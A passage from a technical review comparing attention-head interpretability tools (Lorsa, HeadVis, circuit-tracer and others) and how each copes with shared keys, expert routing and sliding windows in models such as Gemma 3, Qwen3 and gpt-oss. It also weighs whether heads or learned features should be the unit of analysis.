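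This makes attention much easier to inspect, but three of the earlier cautions apply. Qwen3-1.7B shares each key-value head between two query heads. If the new units follow the original Lorsa design, they have no such constraint, so two units that look independent may rely on information that the model can't change for one without changing it for the other. The model also normalises queries and keys, so the list of feature pairs can miss features that act by lengthening a key. Finally, errors can build up when every layer is replaced. Kamath and colleagues tried other replacements for attention layers, but accumulated errors dominated the graphs, so they chose autoencoders on the residual stream instead.

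Qwen3-1.7B has neither experts nor windows. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* labels the units for its first layer "16k" and "k64", presumably 16,000 units of which 64 are active. A version for gpt-oss-20b would need the right mask for each layer and training texts much longer than the window. He and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens for Llama. Passages of that length would fit within the window of Gemma 3 27B's local layers, so training a replacement for one of those layers on them wouldn't reveal an error in the mask.

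### HeadVis

Unlike Lorsa, HeadVis shows what existing heads do across ordinary text. It displays the passages where a head attends most strongly, plots the head's queries, keys and outputs, and lists the feature pairs that contribute to any attention weight. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and published a demonstration for Gemma 3 1B.

One of their examples is a head that an earlier study described as measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text it had three unrelated behaviours: it attended from a newline to the previous newline, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front of them. A circuit study that used only line breaks would have given this head a label that is wrong on most of the text where it is active. The tool's explanations were also incomplete. Judging by the feature pairs, the head seemed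 to handle all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Another head was hard to understand until Luger and colleagues wrote their own test sentences. They used 185 sentences such as "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one city was always foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was less clear on real text. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" for no obvious reason. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head responded to the mismatch with Ivory Coast. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

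This is key composition in a deployed model, and attention maps alone would not have shown it. In a model with shared keys, the information about Zambia would enter the key of every head in the group, so an analyst should check the other heads before concluding that this is the one that uses the earlier head's output.

Some displays depend on the basis of a head's weights, which is arbitrary. HeadVis uses principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the directions in which vectors vary most, to see whether a head's activations form separate clusters. For queries and keys, an equivalent set of weights could stretch some directions and change the plot. The plot of outputs is more reliable because those vectors are in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues report a cosine similarity of −0.47 between countries and their own cities. Its size is partly arbitrary, but its negative sign isn't,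 because changing the basis doesn't alter the dot product of a query and a key. Angles between keys are less arbitrary in Gemma 3, which normalises queries and keys. Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them.

The published demonstration for Gemma 3 1B shows that HeadVis runs on a model with shared keys and sliding windows. To account for both, users would want to see each head's group and layer type next to its other statistics. Adding these is a small job because HeadVis lets users colour and sort heads by any quantity. To study local heads, users also need passages longer than the window, and Luger and colleagues say that heads have been studied too little on long texts. The open-source release includes the display but not the server that computes feature pairs. It also lacks the option to type in new sentences, which the foreign-city test relied on.

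### How far each tool accounts for the architecture

| Tool | Demonstrated or listed models | Shared keys and values | Experts | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens bridge | includes Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Qwen3 expert models | user must choose head or group | reads router scores; user must control the selection | model's mask, worth checking on long text |
| nnsight | includes Gemma 3 and gpt-oss | user must choose head or group | user can change the selection if the router is a separate module | model's mask |
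| circuit-tracer | Gemma 3; gpt-oss-20b listed by a fork | correct for values, keys not explained | routing hidden inside transcoders | correct for what heads copy, not for why |
| QK attributions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | formula holds, edits need separate keys | gradients assume the same experts | competing tokens must be added |
| Lorsa and complete replacement models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | ignored in the original design | none in these models | none in these models |
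| HeadVis | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 1B | user must add the group | routing not shown | user must add the layer type |

The tools handle mixture-of-experts layers least well. Three of the six can handle shared values or sliding windows correctly with little or no change, because neither feature changes the basic formula for a head. None of them represents a head's effect on the router as a separate step.

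### Heads or features as the unit of analysis

The line-width head is a good argument for replacing heads with learned features in the analysis. If one head does three unrelated things, it has no single function, and removing it to study one behaviour also removes the other two. Learned features could give each behaviour its own node.

There is less evidence for the second argument, that single behaviours are spread over several heads (attention superposition). In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues traced about half of the Lorsa units to a single head and the rest to two or more, though elsewhere they put the second share at only 25%. Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. They want an example in which each head looks meaningless alone and the behaviour appears only when several are viewed together. A Lorsa unit spread over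 several heads doesn't necessarily meet that standard. For example, one unit that predicts a repeated "you" draws almost equally on two heads, but both are induction heads that researchers could have identified separately.

Heads in a group share keys and values, so when two of them have nearly the same attention pattern, the division of their output between them is almost arbitrary, as the section on QK and OV matrices explained. In that case, treating the pair as one unit describes the model more accurately than scoring each head separately.

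Learned units can also split up a single mechanism. An induction head follows one simple rule, which is to copy whatever token it attends to, but this involves many directions in the residual stream, and a Lorsa unit can write only one. So the list of units that He and colleagues give for Pythia-160M has separate ones for induction on "ve", on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Luger and colleagues point out that all current methods of this kind share this limitation, and they suspect that some units of attention can't be reduced to a single direction.

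Kamath and colleagues also found a case in which the choice of head explained much more than the features on the attended token. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, information moved from the "banana" token, but the features there didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched and wrote a signal of plausibility, while another set attended to it when the colour didn't match and wrote a signal of contradiction. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that added up all heads between two features would have hidden this mechanism.

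Heads are also parts of the model, so an experimenter can remove one exactly, whereas a learned unit comes with an error that may contain the effect under study. The architectural limits apply to heads too, since a window is set for a whole layer of heads and a key is shared by a group of them. For models like gpt-oss-20b, the evidence therefore currently favours keeping query heads as the units that move information and using features to describe what they match and copy, as Kamath and colleagues do. Learned units are most useful for heads with several behaviours and for pairs of heads that can't be told apart.

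A compromise would be to split heads within the model's existing architecture. Luger and colleagues suggest replacing the line-width head with three heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce its output. In a grouped-query model, the three could keep the group's key and value matrices, differ only in their queries and outputs, and attend over the same window as the original head. If the split failed under those restrictions but worked with separate keys, the extra keys would be doing something that the original head cannot do.
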